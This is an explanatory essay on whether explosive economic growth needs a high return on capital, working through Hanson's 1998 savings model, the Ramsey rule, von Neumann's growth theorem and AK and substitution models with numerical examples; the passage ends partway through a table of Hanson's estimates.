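# Does explosive economic growth require a high rate of return on general capital?

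## The question and the terms it uses

Explosive economic growth is growth of the world's output at about ten times today's pace, which writers on the subject usually take to mean 30% a year or more. Output now grows a little over 3% a year; the International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that to cause explosive growth, a technology would have to greatly raise the return on the worst investment anyone still makes, and therefore the return on almost every kind of capital. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what "capital", "return" and "requires" mean.

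Imagine a simple economy of a hundred machines that need no workers and can build copies of themselves. In a year, after replacing those that have worn out, they can build five more. If the owners use every machine to build machines, the stock grows to 105, then to about 110, and the economy grows at 5% a year. If they use half the machines to bake bread, it grows at 2.5%. Saving more cannot raise growth above 5%, because at that rate the owners already save everything. For the economy to grow at 30%, either a hundred machines must become able to build thirty more in a year, or improvements from outside must let the same machines do more each year. It is not obvious whether an outside improvement amounts to a higher return on capital, and much depends on the answer.

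### Capital, investment and output

Hanson uses "capital" for anything that helps make products people want. A concert is a product, and the musician's skill is capital. General capital, in this broad sense, includes machines, buildings, software, skills and the results of research. Official statistics cover only part of it. The US stock of fixed assets was worth $91.5 trillion at the end of 2024, according to *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets* on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. That figure includes buildings, equipment, software and research, but not skills.

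Investment is the part of a year's output that goes into making capital instead of into consumption. The think tank ITIF (2026) put productive investment in 2024 at 17% of gross domestic product in the United States and 31% in China. A broader definition of capital gives a larger share. In Hanson's model, which combines every kind of capital, the world in 1995 devoted 56% of its gross income to making more capital.

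Some of that effort only maintains the existing capital stock. DBnomics' *Consumption of fixed capital*, a copy of the official series, puts US depreciation, the yearly loss of capital to wear and obsolescence, at $4.82 trillion in 2024. That is about 5% of the stock. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* puts depreciation at 16.7% of the country's gross income in 2023, so Americans have to invest about a sixth of what they earn to keep the capital they have. Together, these series imply a capital stock worth about 3.2 years of output.

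The capital share, α, is the part of output that goes to the owners of capital; workers get the rest. For US private business it was 42% in 2024, according to FRED's *Private Business Sector*. For the whole economy, FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* puts labour's share at 57% in 2023, which leaves 43% for capital, up from 36 or 37% in the 1950s and 1960s. These shares are gross, meaning they include the money owners must spend on replacing worn-out assets. The Tax Foundation estimates that capital's net share, which excludes that money, is between 22.6% and 31.7% of US net income, depending on whether self-employed proprietors' earnings count as pay or profit.

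A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common one is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A is whatever makes a given amount of capital and labour produce more. Economists call A total factor productivity. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use this form with an exponent of 0.3 on capital. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, the exponent on capital equals the capital share, which is why one letter does for both.

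In growth rates, the formula makes output growth the sum of growth in A, α times growth in K, and (1−α) times growth in L. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in US private business outside farming, capital input grew 2.7% and labour input 1.1% in 2025. With α at about 0.4, capital and labour together contributed 1.7 percentage points to output growth. Productivity added 0.8 points, and output grew 2.6%, with the 0.1-point difference due to rounding.

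The exponent α determines how much output rises when only capital grows. With α at 0.4, doubling capital alone raises output by only 32%, because the same workers have to run twice as many machines. In the economy of self-copying machines, α is 1, so doubling the machines doubles output.

### What "the return on capital" can mean

A figure for the return on capital in the United States can honestly be 3%, 8% or 13%.

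Depreciation accounts for one of the gaps, the one between gross and net returns. Owners of capital receive about 42% of a year's output, and their capital is worth about 3.2 years of output, so each dollar of capital earns a gross return of roughly 13 cents a year. About 5 cents of that replaces what wears out, leaving a net return of about 8%. A machine that yields 5% a year and loses 5% of its value adds nothing, so growth depends on the net return.

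Two published estimates are similar. Equitable Growth's *Dynamic Efficiency, Private Capital, and Taxpayer Investments in Government Wealth* divides capital's 30% share of net income by a capital stock worth at most four years of that income, and gets 7.5%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Returns for Domestic Nonfinancial Business* (2026), divides the yearly surplus of nonfinancial corporations by the value of their produced assets. For 2024 it finds 10.7% before tax and 8.7% after. The before-tax figure has ranged from 6.9% to 11.4% since 1970, and even its mid-1960s peak of 13.6% was far below a 30% return.

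All of these are averages, total profit divided by total capital. An investor considering one more project needs the marginal return, the yield on the next dollar. Hanson's claim is about the marginal project, the one with the lowest expected return among those people carry out. National accounts do not record its yield, so we have to infer it. Reis (2022), in *Which r-star, public bonds or private investment?*, notes that average and marginal returns are equal under constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. This equality also requires competition. A firm with market power earns part of its profit from its market position, and buying another machine does not increase that part. Farhi and Gourio (2018) found that rising market power and rising economic risk together explain most of the growing spread between the US return on capital and the riskless rate.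 The marginal return is therefore probably somewhat below the measured average of about 8%, though Equitable Growth doubts that it is much lower.

The average return on capital can be a very misleading guide to what additional capital would earn. Bureau of Economic Analysis figures for 2024 range from 3.0% in utilities to 80.7% in construction, with durable-goods manufacturing at 6.6%. The construction figure is high partly because the industry data count proprietors' income as profit, although much of what a self-employed builder earns is really pay. Even with that corrected, nobody would expect another billion dollars of construction equipment to earn 80%.

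An investment can also benefit people who put no money into it. When a company develops a better process, for example, rivals who copy it profit too. The investor's return is the market return, r, and the return to everyone, including the investor, is the total return, R. The internality, i, is the market return as a fraction of the total return, so r = iR. If an investment does outsiders more harm than good, such as by luring away a rival's customers without improving anything, i is greater than one.

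One piece of the gap between r and R is easy to see. Tax takes 2 of the 10.7 points that corporations earn, so on that account alone investors keep about 81% of the yield. Knowledge that leaks to others is much harder to price. Hanson's figures for 1995 are a market return of 5% and a total return of 10%, or 15% gross. But the 5% comes out of a model of savers, and the internality of 50% that turns it into 10% is one that he assumed, in his own words, "somewhat arbitrarily". The 10% is best read as an illustration. (A "total" return appears in Reis too, and it is something else: business profit divided by private and public capital together. Adding roads and railways to the bottom of the fraction adds nothing to the measured profit on top, so the result is lower than the private return.)

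Returns also depend on risk. The closest thing to a riskless return after inflation is the yield on inflation-indexed US government bonds. For ten-year bonds it averaged 2.78% in October 2026, up from 2.18% in June, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*. Businesses have to offer investors more because their projects can fail. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026) calculate in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* that American shares returned 6.6% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2025, against 1.6% for long bonds and 0.5% for Treasury bills. Òscar Jordà and colleagues, in research that Equitable Growth excerpts, found average returns of 6 to 8% for risky assets and 1 to 3% for safe ones in peacetime.

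Safe and risky returns do not move together. Reis found that the return on US private capital had stayed roughly flat for fifty years while a large gap opened between it and the return on government bonds. Between 2000 and 2020, the gap widened by 1 to 3 percentage points. A low bond yield is therefore weak evidence of a low return on capital. The r in Hanson's argument is the risky return, which is what an investor earns on the marginal project after depreciation and inflation.

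### Fast, accelerating and infinite growth

The 30% threshold comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. Davidson defined explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries, and asked whether it could happen by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu tightened the definition by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Without that requirement, the definition would include a world that lost half its output in a disaster and regained most of it the next year.

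| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times as large |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times as large |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times as large |

Every row of the table describes exponential growth, in which the rate stays the same from year to year. At 30% a year, an economy would grow to nearly five times its original size in six years.

Growth accelerates when the growth rate itself rises. World output has followed this pattern over the long run. By the estimates that Davidson uses, its growth rate first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400, and 3% shortly after 1900. More recently, growth in the richest economies has not accelerated, and their output per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. Under Davidson's definition, growth would still count as explosive if it accelerated from 3% to 30% a year over a few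 decades and then stayed at 30%.

Some accelerating paths reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to output, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast (dY/dt = aY², where a is a constant). Starting from 3% a year, the first doubling takes about 17 years, the next about 8, and the one after that about 4. The doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 33 years. Growth passes 30% a year in year 30, when output is ten times its starting level, and output becomes infinite a little over three years later. Erdil and Besiroglu call this pattern hyperbolic growth, and any exponent on Y above one produces it, with a different date. Davidson reports that a curve of this family, which his colleague David Roodman fitted to data going back to 10,000 BCE, reaches infinity by 2047. No real economy will produce infinite output, so the formula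 must break down by that date. Growth can also accelerate without output ever becoming infinite. If the growth rate rises by one percentage point every year, it eventually passes any given level, but output is finite on every date.

In the strict sense, an economic singularity is infinite growth; in a looser sense, it is any growth that keeps accelerating. Hanson uses the term still more loosely, for any very large growth rate of consumption per head. The return on capital that a singularity requires depends on which sense is meant. Machines building machines can sustain steady 30% growth only if their net return is at least 30%, but that return need not rise. For growth to accelerate without limit, the return must keep rising too.

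### Three readings of "requires"

The claim that explosive growth requires a high return may be a claim about arithmetic. Capital that grows only through reinvestment cannot grow faster than its rate of return. In the machine economy, this limit was 5%, whatever the owners did. The limit is set by the total return, R, regardless of who receives it.

The claim may instead be about behaviour. People who expect to be 30% richer next year have little reason to consume less now, so they will invest only for a high return. If so, fast growth of consumption per head goes together with a high market return, r, whatever causes the growth.

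The strongest reading is that a high return must come first and cause the growth. This reading would be the most useful to a forecaster. If it is right, a technology that cannot raise returns across most of the economy cannot start explosive growth, however well it works in its own field.

Hanson's essay contains all three claims, but none of them implies the others. If a free discovery each year made every machine and every worker 30% more productive, output would grow at 30% a year with no net investment. The arithmetic ceiling would not apply, because it limits only growth by accumulation. The market return would still rise, because savers who see themselves getting richer want a high return. But growth would be raising the return, which is the reverse of the causal claim.

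A government could also own all the machines, with each hundred able to build forty more in a year, and keep three-quarters of them building machines. The economy would then grow at 30% on a total return of 40%, as the arithmetic allows, without anyone having to be persuaded to save. The claim about behaviour also no longer applies if the population grows as fast as output, because people are then not getting richer. And a high return produces no growth if the owners of the machines consume the whole yield, since the economy is then the same size next year.

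## How the return on capital limits growth by accumulation

The economy of self-copying machines could not grow faster than its return on capital, because only machines could make machines. An economy with workers and improving technology has no such simple ceiling, but its growth rate still has a definite relation to its return on capital. We can derive that relation from what the owners of the capital stock earn and how fast the stock grows, without a theory of how people save.

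Owners receive the share α of output. If firms compete, and each unit of capital earns what the last unit adds to output, then the gross return is that share of output divided by the capital stock:

r + δ = αY/K

The stock grows by gross investment, vY, minus what wears out, δK. In steady growth, capital and output grow at the same rate, so

g + δ = vY/K

Both equations contain Y/K. Dividing one by the other removes it and leaves (r + δ)/(g + δ) = α/v, which rearranges to

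r − g = (α/v − 1)(g + δ)

Suppose that owners of capital receive a third of output, that the economy invests 20% of output, and that capital loses 5% of its value a year. The return on capital is then about 8% when the economy grows 3% a year, which is close to the American average, and about 53% when it grows 30% a year. At the higher growth rate, the capital stock also has to be much smaller relative to output, because a fifth of output could not expand a larger stock that fast. The stock is worth two and a half years of output at 3% growth and about seven months of output at 30%.

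The same relation is simpler in net terms. Net investment is gK and capital's net income is rK, so the net saving fraction, s, is g/r, and g = sr. In the example, s is 36% at the slow rate and 56% at the fast one.

The equations hold for any steady growth, whatever its cause. They therefore support the view that a high return normally accompanies explosive growth, but they do not show which causes the other.

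### Growth above the return

Growth can exceed the return in this formula if v is larger than α. The economy then invests more than capital earns, and the difference has to come out of wages.

Economists regard an economy as wasteful, or dynamically inefficient, when its growth rate g exceeds its return on capital r. If an economy grows at 3% and its capital earns 2%, each 100 units of capital bring in 2 units a year, but the owners must invest 3 to keep capital in step with output. If people consume one unit of capital now and keep the stock that much smaller relative to output from then on, they lose 0.02 units of income in the next year but need to invest 0.03 units less. They can consume more now and in every later year, so everyone is better off. The boundary, where r equals g, is called the Golden Rule.

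Economists have long disputed whether real economies are on the wrong side of that boundary. Abel, Mankiw and colleagues (1989), in *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency*, compared capital's gross income with gross investment, in effect α with v, so that they didn't have to measure a rate of return. In the United States, capital income exceeded gross investment in every year from 1929 to 1985, by more than 8% of national product. The same was true in every year from 1960 to 1984 in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan, though not necessarily by the same margin. Even Japan, which invested 28% of its product in 1984, had capital income of 38%.

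Critics object that "capital income" in the national accounts includes some pay of the self-employed and rent for land, neither of which comes from investment. Geerolf (2018), in *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency*, removed both. The land correction matters most in Japan, where Geerolf estimates land rents at around 17% of output, compared with about 5% in the older work. The Japanese surplus that Abel and colleagues found was never above 18% of national product, so deducting land rents of that size removes nearly all of it. After the corrections, no advanced economy passed the test for efficiency, and Japan and South Korea failed outright, with investment consistently above capital income.

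A country that does not pass the 1989 test has not necessarily over-accumulated capital. Bloise and Reichlin (2023) point out that the test is inconclusive when capital income exceeds investment in some years and falls short in others, as it does in most of Geerolf's countries. Barbie, Hagedorn and Kaul also criticise the test in *Assessing Aggregate Tests of Efficiency for Dynamic Economies*, but using a different test they find robust evidence that the United States does not over-accumulate capital.

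China is the clearest case of over-investment. Luo, Kinugasa and Kajitani (2018), in *Dynamic efficiency in world economy*, compared about thirty large economies and found that Chinese investment exceeded capital income by 4.89% of output, before correcting for land or self-employment. In the United States, France and Japan, corrected capital income was lower than investment in some post-war decades, but most large economies have since trended towards efficiency.

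There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that r can stay below g. Land rent grows with output, so if the interest rate were below the growth rate, each future year's rent would be worth more today than the previous year's, and the price of land would be infinite. Long before that, people would put their savings into land instead of building surplus machines. İmrohoroğlu (2023), in *MPK &lt; g*, examines an exception in which a tax on land sales makes land less attractive and keeps its price finite even when the return is below growth. In a model fitted to American data, a sales tax of 6.18% was enough to push the return on capital below the growth rate, unless public pensions replaced at least 70% of earnings and so reduced the need to save. This shows that the condition is possible in a realistic setting, but it does not measure whether the American economy meets it. İmrohoroğlu lists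 several obstacles to measuring that, including that the accounts yield an average return, while the theory needs a marginal one.

Low yields on government bonds do not settle the dispute either. Abel and colleagues built an example of an efficient economy in which the safe rate is always negative. Savers accept this return because the value of real assets is so uncertain.

So growth above the return is possible, and a very large economy has probably experienced it. For a world growing at 30% to keep its return at today's 8% in the same way, investment would have to be 2.7 times capital's income, because the ratio of r + δ to g + δ would be 13 to 35. That means investing 90% of output if capital receives a third of output, and an impossible 113% if it receives 42%, the American gross share. Over-investment on a scale more like China's, such as 45% of output with a capital share of 40%, would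 lower the return only to 26%.

Geerolf's corrections have a smaller effect on the calculation. If 5 percentage points of the roughly one-third of income attributed to capital are really land rent, then 30% growth with 20% of output invested implies a return on capital of 45% instead of 53%.

### Why ordinary accumulation stalls

No economy has ever achieved explosive growth by saving more, because capital has diminishing returns. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Solow built the standard model of how diminishing returns eventually stop growth from accumulation alone.

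Consider the case of an economy with fixed technology, a fixed number of workers, and capital worth two and a half years of output. It invests 20% of output each year, which is 8% of the capital stock. After 5% for wear, the stock grows by 3%. But with α at one third, doubling the capital stock raises output, and therefore investment, by only 26%, while the cost of replacing worn-out capital doubles. By the time the stock has doubled, all investment goes to replacement, and growth stops after a one-time gain in output. The return has fallen from 8.3% to 3.3%.

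If the economy then doubles its investment share to 40%, it grows for a while and stops again, with output 41% higher and the return on capital slightly negative. Saving more raises output and lowers the return, but it doesn't produce lasting growth.

Lasting growth in this kind of economy has to come from rising productivity. Accumulation still helps, because each improvement in productivity makes more capital worth having. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones show that output per worker grows in the long run at the rate of productivity growth divided by 1 − α, where α is capital's share of income. When α is one third, output per worker grows 1.5 times as fast as productivity, so growth of 30% a year would require productivity to rise by 20% a year.

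If machines could do more of the work, capital's share, α, would be higher, diminishing returns would set in more slowly, and the multiplier would be larger. At an α of 0.8, the multiplier is 5. At an α of 1, the formula breaks down because accumulation can sustain growth on its own.

### When output is proportional to capital

Economists call the case in which α equals 1 the AK model, after its formula:

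Y = AK

A is now the yearly output of a unit of capital, and the return doesn't fall as capital accumulates. The net return is A − δ and growth is vA − δ. The economy of self-copying machines worked this way.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, in a world where machines can do everything workers do. People may still work and add to output, but machines soon outnumber them so heavily that the workers' share of output approaches zero.

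An economy without workers needs a higher return on capital to grow at any given rate than one with workers, unless people save far more. The table gives the return needed for steady growth of 30%, assuming 5% depreciation.

| Share of output invested | Return if capital gets a third of output | Return if capital gets all output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 170% |
| 33% | 30% | 100% |
| 50% | 18% | 65% |
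| 80% | 10% | 39% |

In the middle column, technology accounts for most of the growth, and an economy with a high saving rate can grow at 30% with a return on capital well below that. In the last column, capital's income is the whole of output. Since investment cannot exceed output, it cannot exceed capital's income, so the return cannot be lower than the growth rate. The exception that China seems to illustrate depends on wages and shrinks as wages become a smaller share of output.

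Land and minerals might restore diminishing returns even after machines had replaced workers. In principle, any fixed resource that production requires turns the AK model back into Solow's, with land in the place of labour. Trammell and Korinek think this matters little for a long time, because natural resources receive less than 5% of income today. If land's share is 5% and capital produces everything else, α is 0.95 and the multiplier is 20. Productivity growth of 1% a year then produces growth of 20%, compared with 1.5% per worker before workers were replaced. At an investment share of 20%, the corresponding return on capital is 114%.

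Explosive growth may also not require machines to replace workers everywhere. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines alone build machines, while consumer goods still need people. The stock of machines grows exponentially, and consumption grows at α times that rate. If α is one third, the stock of machines would have to grow by 90% a year for consumption to grow by 30%. The return would then be enormous measured in machines, but smaller measured in consumer goods, because machines keep getting cheaper.

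### Machines that replace workers imperfectly

Between Solow's economy and the AK model lies a range of cases in which capital can stand in for labour, but not perfectly. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily. If the cost of labour rises by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms that minimise their costs raise the ratio of capital to labour by σ%. The usual production function with a constant σ is

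Y = A × [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where a is the weight of capital and A is again productivity.

When σ is below one, labour is a bottleneck. However many machines there are, output cannot exceed a limit set by the number of workers, and the return on further machines falls to nothing. When σ is above one, capital and labour are gross substitutes. As capital piles up, the labour term in the formula becomes negligible beside the capital term. Leaving it out gives

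Y ≈ A × a^(σ/(σ−1)) × K

which is the AK model again. The marginal product of capital, meaning what one more unit adds to output, still falls as the economy accumulates, but it falls towards a positive floor, A × a^(σ/(σ−1)), and never goes below it.

Gross substitution is not enough for explosive growth. Suppose a is one half, σ is 2, and productivity is 1, with 30% of output invested and depreciation of 5% a year. The floor on the return on capital, before depreciation, is one half squared, or 25% a year. Investing 30% of output then adds 7.5% a year to the capital stock in the long run, which leaves growth of 2.5% a year after depreciation.

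| Capital per worker (start = 1) | Marginal product | Net return | Growth of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 32.5% | 12% |
| 100 | 27.5% | 22.5% | 4% |
| without limit | 25% | 20% | 2.5% |

Growth continues for ever without technical progress, but its long-run rate is only 2.5% a year, slower than the world economy grows today, with a net return of 20%. Making the machines perfect substitutes for workers would raise long-run growth to 10%. Reaching 30% with σ unchanged would require productivity to be 4.7 times as high, which would raise the net return to 112%. The ease of substitution determines whether accumulation can continue for ever, but its speed depends mostly on how much a machine produces relative to what it costs.

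With a lower σ, even permanent growth may be impossible. At 1.5 the floor is 12.5%, and saving 30% of that does not cover depreciation, so the economy stalls as it does in Solow's model, even though its inputs are gross substitutes. With these numbers, permanent growth requires a σ above about 1.63. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make the same point in general terms: an elasticity of one or less rules out growth by accumulation alone, but the threshold may be anywhere above one.

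Trammell and Korinek report that the best current estimates of σ are one or lower, so the whole case depends on machines that are not yet numerous or cheap enough. Even extensive automation need not change this. Aghion and colleagues describe an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, until almost none are left. Because every task is essential and tasks substitute poorly for one another, the few that people still do become relatively expensive. Capital's share settles near a third and growth stays steady. If automation proceeds this way, the middle column of the earlier table still applies.

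### Growth that reaches infinity

In the AK model the return is constant and so is growth. For growth to accelerate without limit, each unit of capital must become more productive as the total rises, for instance because a richer economy also does more research. A simple equation covers this and the earlier cases together:

dK/dt = cK^(1+φ)

Here c is a constant, dK/dt is the yearly addition to capital after depreciation, and the growth rate is cK^φ. If φ is negative, growth slows as capital accumulates, roughly as it does in Solow's economy. If φ is zero, growth is constant. If φ is positive, the growth rate rises with the stock, and capital becomes infinite after

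T = 1/(φcK₀^φ)

years, where K₀ is the initial stock. Since cK₀^φ is the initial growth rate, T is one divided by φ times that rate. With initial growth of 5% and φ of 0.5, the date is 40 years away.

Most of the acceleration comes late. The growth rate is 2 divided by the number of years left, so it takes 20 years to go from 5% to 10%. It passes 30% after a little over 33 years, when the capital stock is 36 times its original size, and reaches 200% a year before the end.

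As growth goes to infinity, so does the return on capital. If the owners reinvest everything, the average return equals the growth rate, and if they reinvest half, it is twice the growth rate. The marginal total return is 1 + φ times the average return, because each new unit of capital also makes all the existing units more productive. For example, if growth is 30%, the owners reinvest everything and φ is 0.5, capital yields 30% on average, but one more unit raises the economy's yearly yield by 45% of that unit's value. An investor who receives the average return gets two thirds of this total, so the internality, or the investor's share of the total return, is 67%. Hanson's distinction between market and total return therefore appears here without any special assumption about copying or leaks.

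The date at which the return becomes infinite depends heavily on φ, whose value is unknown. Lowering φ from 0.5 to 0.05 moves that date from 40 years away to 400. The return can also rise without limit while staying finite on every date. This happens in Trammell and Korinek's version, where A grows at a constant rate because of outside progress. The number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next.

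### Von Neumann's theorem

The argument so far has assumed one kind of capital, but in reality machines need steel, steelworks need machines, and both need electricity. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945) that a single rate of return still limits growth when capital goods depend on each other in this way. He first presented the paper at Princeton in 1932, and *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium* (Zalai, 2003) dates the German original to 1937.

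Von Neumann starts from a list of production processes. Each uses certain quantities of goods at the start of a year and produces certain quantities at the end. A machine that lasts several years goes in as one good and comes out as another, a machine one year older. There can be any number of goods and more processes than goods, so part of the problem is to find which processes a competitive economy would use.

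An example with two goods illustrates his result. In a year, a tonne of steel makes two machines, and a machine makes 0.845 tonnes of steel before it wears out. An economy that starts with 100 tonnes of steel and 154 machines has 130 tonnes of steel and 200 machines a year later, 30% more of each. No other mixture lets both stocks grow faster, so the greatest growth factor is 1.3.

If the interest rate is 20%, a tonne of steel must cost at least 1.67 times as much as a machine for steel-to-machines to make no profit after interest, and at most 1.42 times as much for machines-to-steel to make none. No price satisfies both conditions, so someone can always profit by borrowing at 20%. The interest rate must reach 30% before a price satisfies both. Steel then costs 1.54 times as much as a machine, and both processes break even. The lowest interest factor that leaves no profit in either process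 is therefore also 1.3.

Von Neumann's theorem is that these two numbers are always equal. One comes from technology alone, without any reference to prices, and the other from prices alone, without any reference to how much of each process the economy runs. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Every process has constant returns to scale.
- Labour and natural resources can expand without limit.
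- Workers consume only necessities, which count among the inputs, and owners reinvest everything else.
- Methods of production do not improve.
- Every good takes part in every process, as an input or an output, if only in a tiny amount.

The last assumption looks absurd. Zalai describes how Kemeny, Morgenstern and Thompson replaced it with the weaker assumptions that every good can be made by some process and that every process uses at least one good. Under these assumptions, an economy may have more than one equilibrium growth factor if one group of processes can run without anything made by the rest. Zalai doubts that the extra solutions have much economic meaning.

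The theorem strongly supports Hanson's claim as a matter of arithmetic. If production methods are fixed, an economy that grows by reinvestment at 30% must have an interest rate of at least 30%, however complex the economy is. A few high-return processes cannot make up for many low-return ones, because in equilibrium any process that earns less than the interest rate is not used. At 30% growth, therefore, even the worst process in use earns at least 30%.

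When owners consume part of their income, the return rises further above growth. Zalai shows that once the model includes luxury consumption, the profit rate is an upper limit on the growth rate rather than equal to it. According to HET Website's *Von Neumann System*, if owners consume a fixed fraction of their profits, the interest rate equals the growth rate divided by the fraction they save. This is g = sr again, now for any number of goods. If owners consume half their profits, growth of 30% requires a return of 60%. Von Neumann's model doesn't determine how much owners would choose to consume, which depends on their preferences, or how high the growth factor of a real economy is.

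The assumption that workers multiply as fast as machines fits no human economy growing at 30% a year, but it would hold if machines did the work. The assumption that methods of production stay fixed is harder to accept. Suppose that machines yield 10% a year before losing 5% to wear, that their owners reinvest the whole net yield, and that free discoveries make every machine 25% more productive each year. Output then grows by 31% in the first year on a net return of 5%, about six times the growth that the theorem allows at that return without technical progress. But the discoveries also raise the return on machines, which reaches 88% net after ten years.

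## What savers require: Hanson's 1998 model of slow and fast growth

Von Neumann's model left open how much of their income the owners of capital consume. In a market economy, that depends on how they weigh consumption now against consumption later. In 1928, the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how high a return would persuade them to postpone consumption, and Hanson's model starts from Ramsey's rule.

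### A saver's choice between now and later

Suppose someone consumes $100 this year and expects to consume $102 next year. They could consume one dollar less now, invest it at a return r, and consume 1 + r dollars more next year. If they value that extra consumption more than the dollar they give up, they should save more. As they do, this year's consumption falls and next year's rises, until saving another dollar no longer makes them better off.

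A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now for two reasons. First, people are impatient. The discount rate, ρ, measures how much less they value an enjoyment because it is a year away. Second, they will be richer next year, and an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. The curvature of utility, η, is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2.

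The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to c^(−η), where c is consumption. The saver has no reason to change plans when

c₀^(−η) = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ) × c₁^(−η)

where c₀ is consumption this year and c₁ is consumption next year. Consumption grows at the rate g_c, so c₁/c₀ is 1 + g_c, and the condition becomes

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g_c)^η

For small rates, this is very nearly

r = ρ + ηg_c

which is the Ramsey rule. With ρ at 3% and η at 1, savers whose consumption grows 2% a year require a return of 5%. If their consumption grows 30% a year, they require 33%, or 33.9% by the exact yearly formula. The approximation gets worse as η rises. With η at 2, the rule gives 63% and the exact formula gives 74%. (If all the rates compound continuously, the simple rule is exact.)

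Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much a nation ought to save. He began without a discount rate, because he thought valuing later enjoyments less was "ethically indefensible", and added one only in the second part of the paper. Hanson uses the same equation to describe what savers actually do.

If technology fixes the return, the rule gives the growth rate of consumption, (r − ρ)/η. If something else fixes that growth rate, the rule gives the return that savers will demand.

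### How large η and ρ are

Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting*, combined 1,711 estimates of η from 158 studies of Britain and the United States. The mean was 1.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 2.05. Those studies most often observe how consumption growth responds to the return on assets, which is the behaviour that matters for Hanson's argument. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, advised the British Treasury on valuing the future benefits of public projects. They put η between 1 and 1.5 for the United Kingdom and recommend 1.25.

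Most estimates for other countries lie between 1 and 2, but estimates for the same country can differ a lot. *Towards a representative social cost of carbon* (2024) lists two for Brazil, 2.09 and 3.34. With those values, 30% growth would require a return of 64% or 101%.

The discount rate is harder to estimate. Freeman and Groom recommend 0.5%, most of the country estimates are close to 1%, and Hanson uses 3%. Experiments in which people choose between money now and money later give far higher figures. *Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies with Wealth in the Utility Function* (2019) reports a median of 35% a year across 43 studies. The median is 43% across 16 newer studies that allow for people's extra preference for immediate rewards. Savers with discount rates that high would have demanded returns several times higher than any market has paid on average, so either the experiments measure something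 other than ρ or people have other reasons to save.

| Values of η and ρ | η | ρ | Return required at 2% growth | Return required at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's model | 1 | 3% | 5% | 33% |
| Advice to the British Treasury | 1.25 | 0.5% | 3% | 38% |
| Average of British and US estimates of η | 1.6 | 1% | 4.2% | 49% |
| Upper end of those estimates | 2 | 1% | 5% | 61% |

All four pairs of values imply similar returns at today's growth rates but very different returns at 30% growth, almost entirely because their values of η differ. Setting Hanson's discount rate to zero would lower the required return only from 33% to 30%.

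Some evidence supports the rule's prediction that interest rates follow growth. Cochrane (2021) uses the rule to explain the decades-long fall in real interest rates by the slowdown in US potential output growth, from 4.5% a year in the 1960s to less than 2%. But slower growth explains the yields on safe bonds better than it explains the return on capital, which Reis found stayed roughly flat for fifty years. Slower population growth also accounts for part of the slowdown, and the rule concerns only consumption per head.

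Specialists don't treat the Ramsey rule as exact. Drupp (2015) surveyed 197 experts on the discount rate that governments should use for the long term, and only a minority recommended the rate that the rule gives with their own values for its terms. Freeman and Groom warn against taking the rule too literally. They also add a separate percentage point for the risk of a typical project, whereas Hanson applies the rule directly to the risky market return. Adding a risk premium would raise the required returns in the table somewhat.

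All this evidence comes from economies growing at a few per cent a year, and nobody has observed how savers behave when their consumption grows by 30%, so I trust the direction of the effect much more than the exact figures.

### Hanson's four equations

Hanson at first thought growth would probably stay slow. In *Why growth may stay slow*, a mailing-list post of 18 March, Hanson (1998) described the supply of savings as basically flat at the historical interest rates of 1 to 3%. Better technology would therefore mostly lead people to invest more at about the same return. Returns would rise substantially only if a technology was so good that, even with most of the world's income invested in related projects, the least attractive of them still paid far more than those rates. Within two weeks, Hanson had turned the draft into a paper about what explosive growth would take.

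The paper's model has four equations:

- **Supply of capital:** r = ρ + ηg_c
- **Demand for capital:** R = R(s)
- **Division of the yield:** r = iR
- **Accounting:** g_c + n = sR

The supply equation is the Ramsey rule. The demand equation describes technology, with R(s) as the total return people would expect on the worst project if they invested a fraction s of the world's net income. The third equation defines internality, and the last is the familiar g = sR, with total growth split into growth of consumption per head and population growth, n.

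For 1995, Hanson puts g_c at 2% and n at 1.4%. With ρ at 3% and η at 1, the market return is 5%. If investors receive half of what their investments yield, the total return is 10%. Total growth of 3.4% then requires a net saving fraction of 34%. Hanson makes the same calculation for three earlier dates:

| Year | g_c | n | r | s/i | R | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 68% | 10% | 34% |
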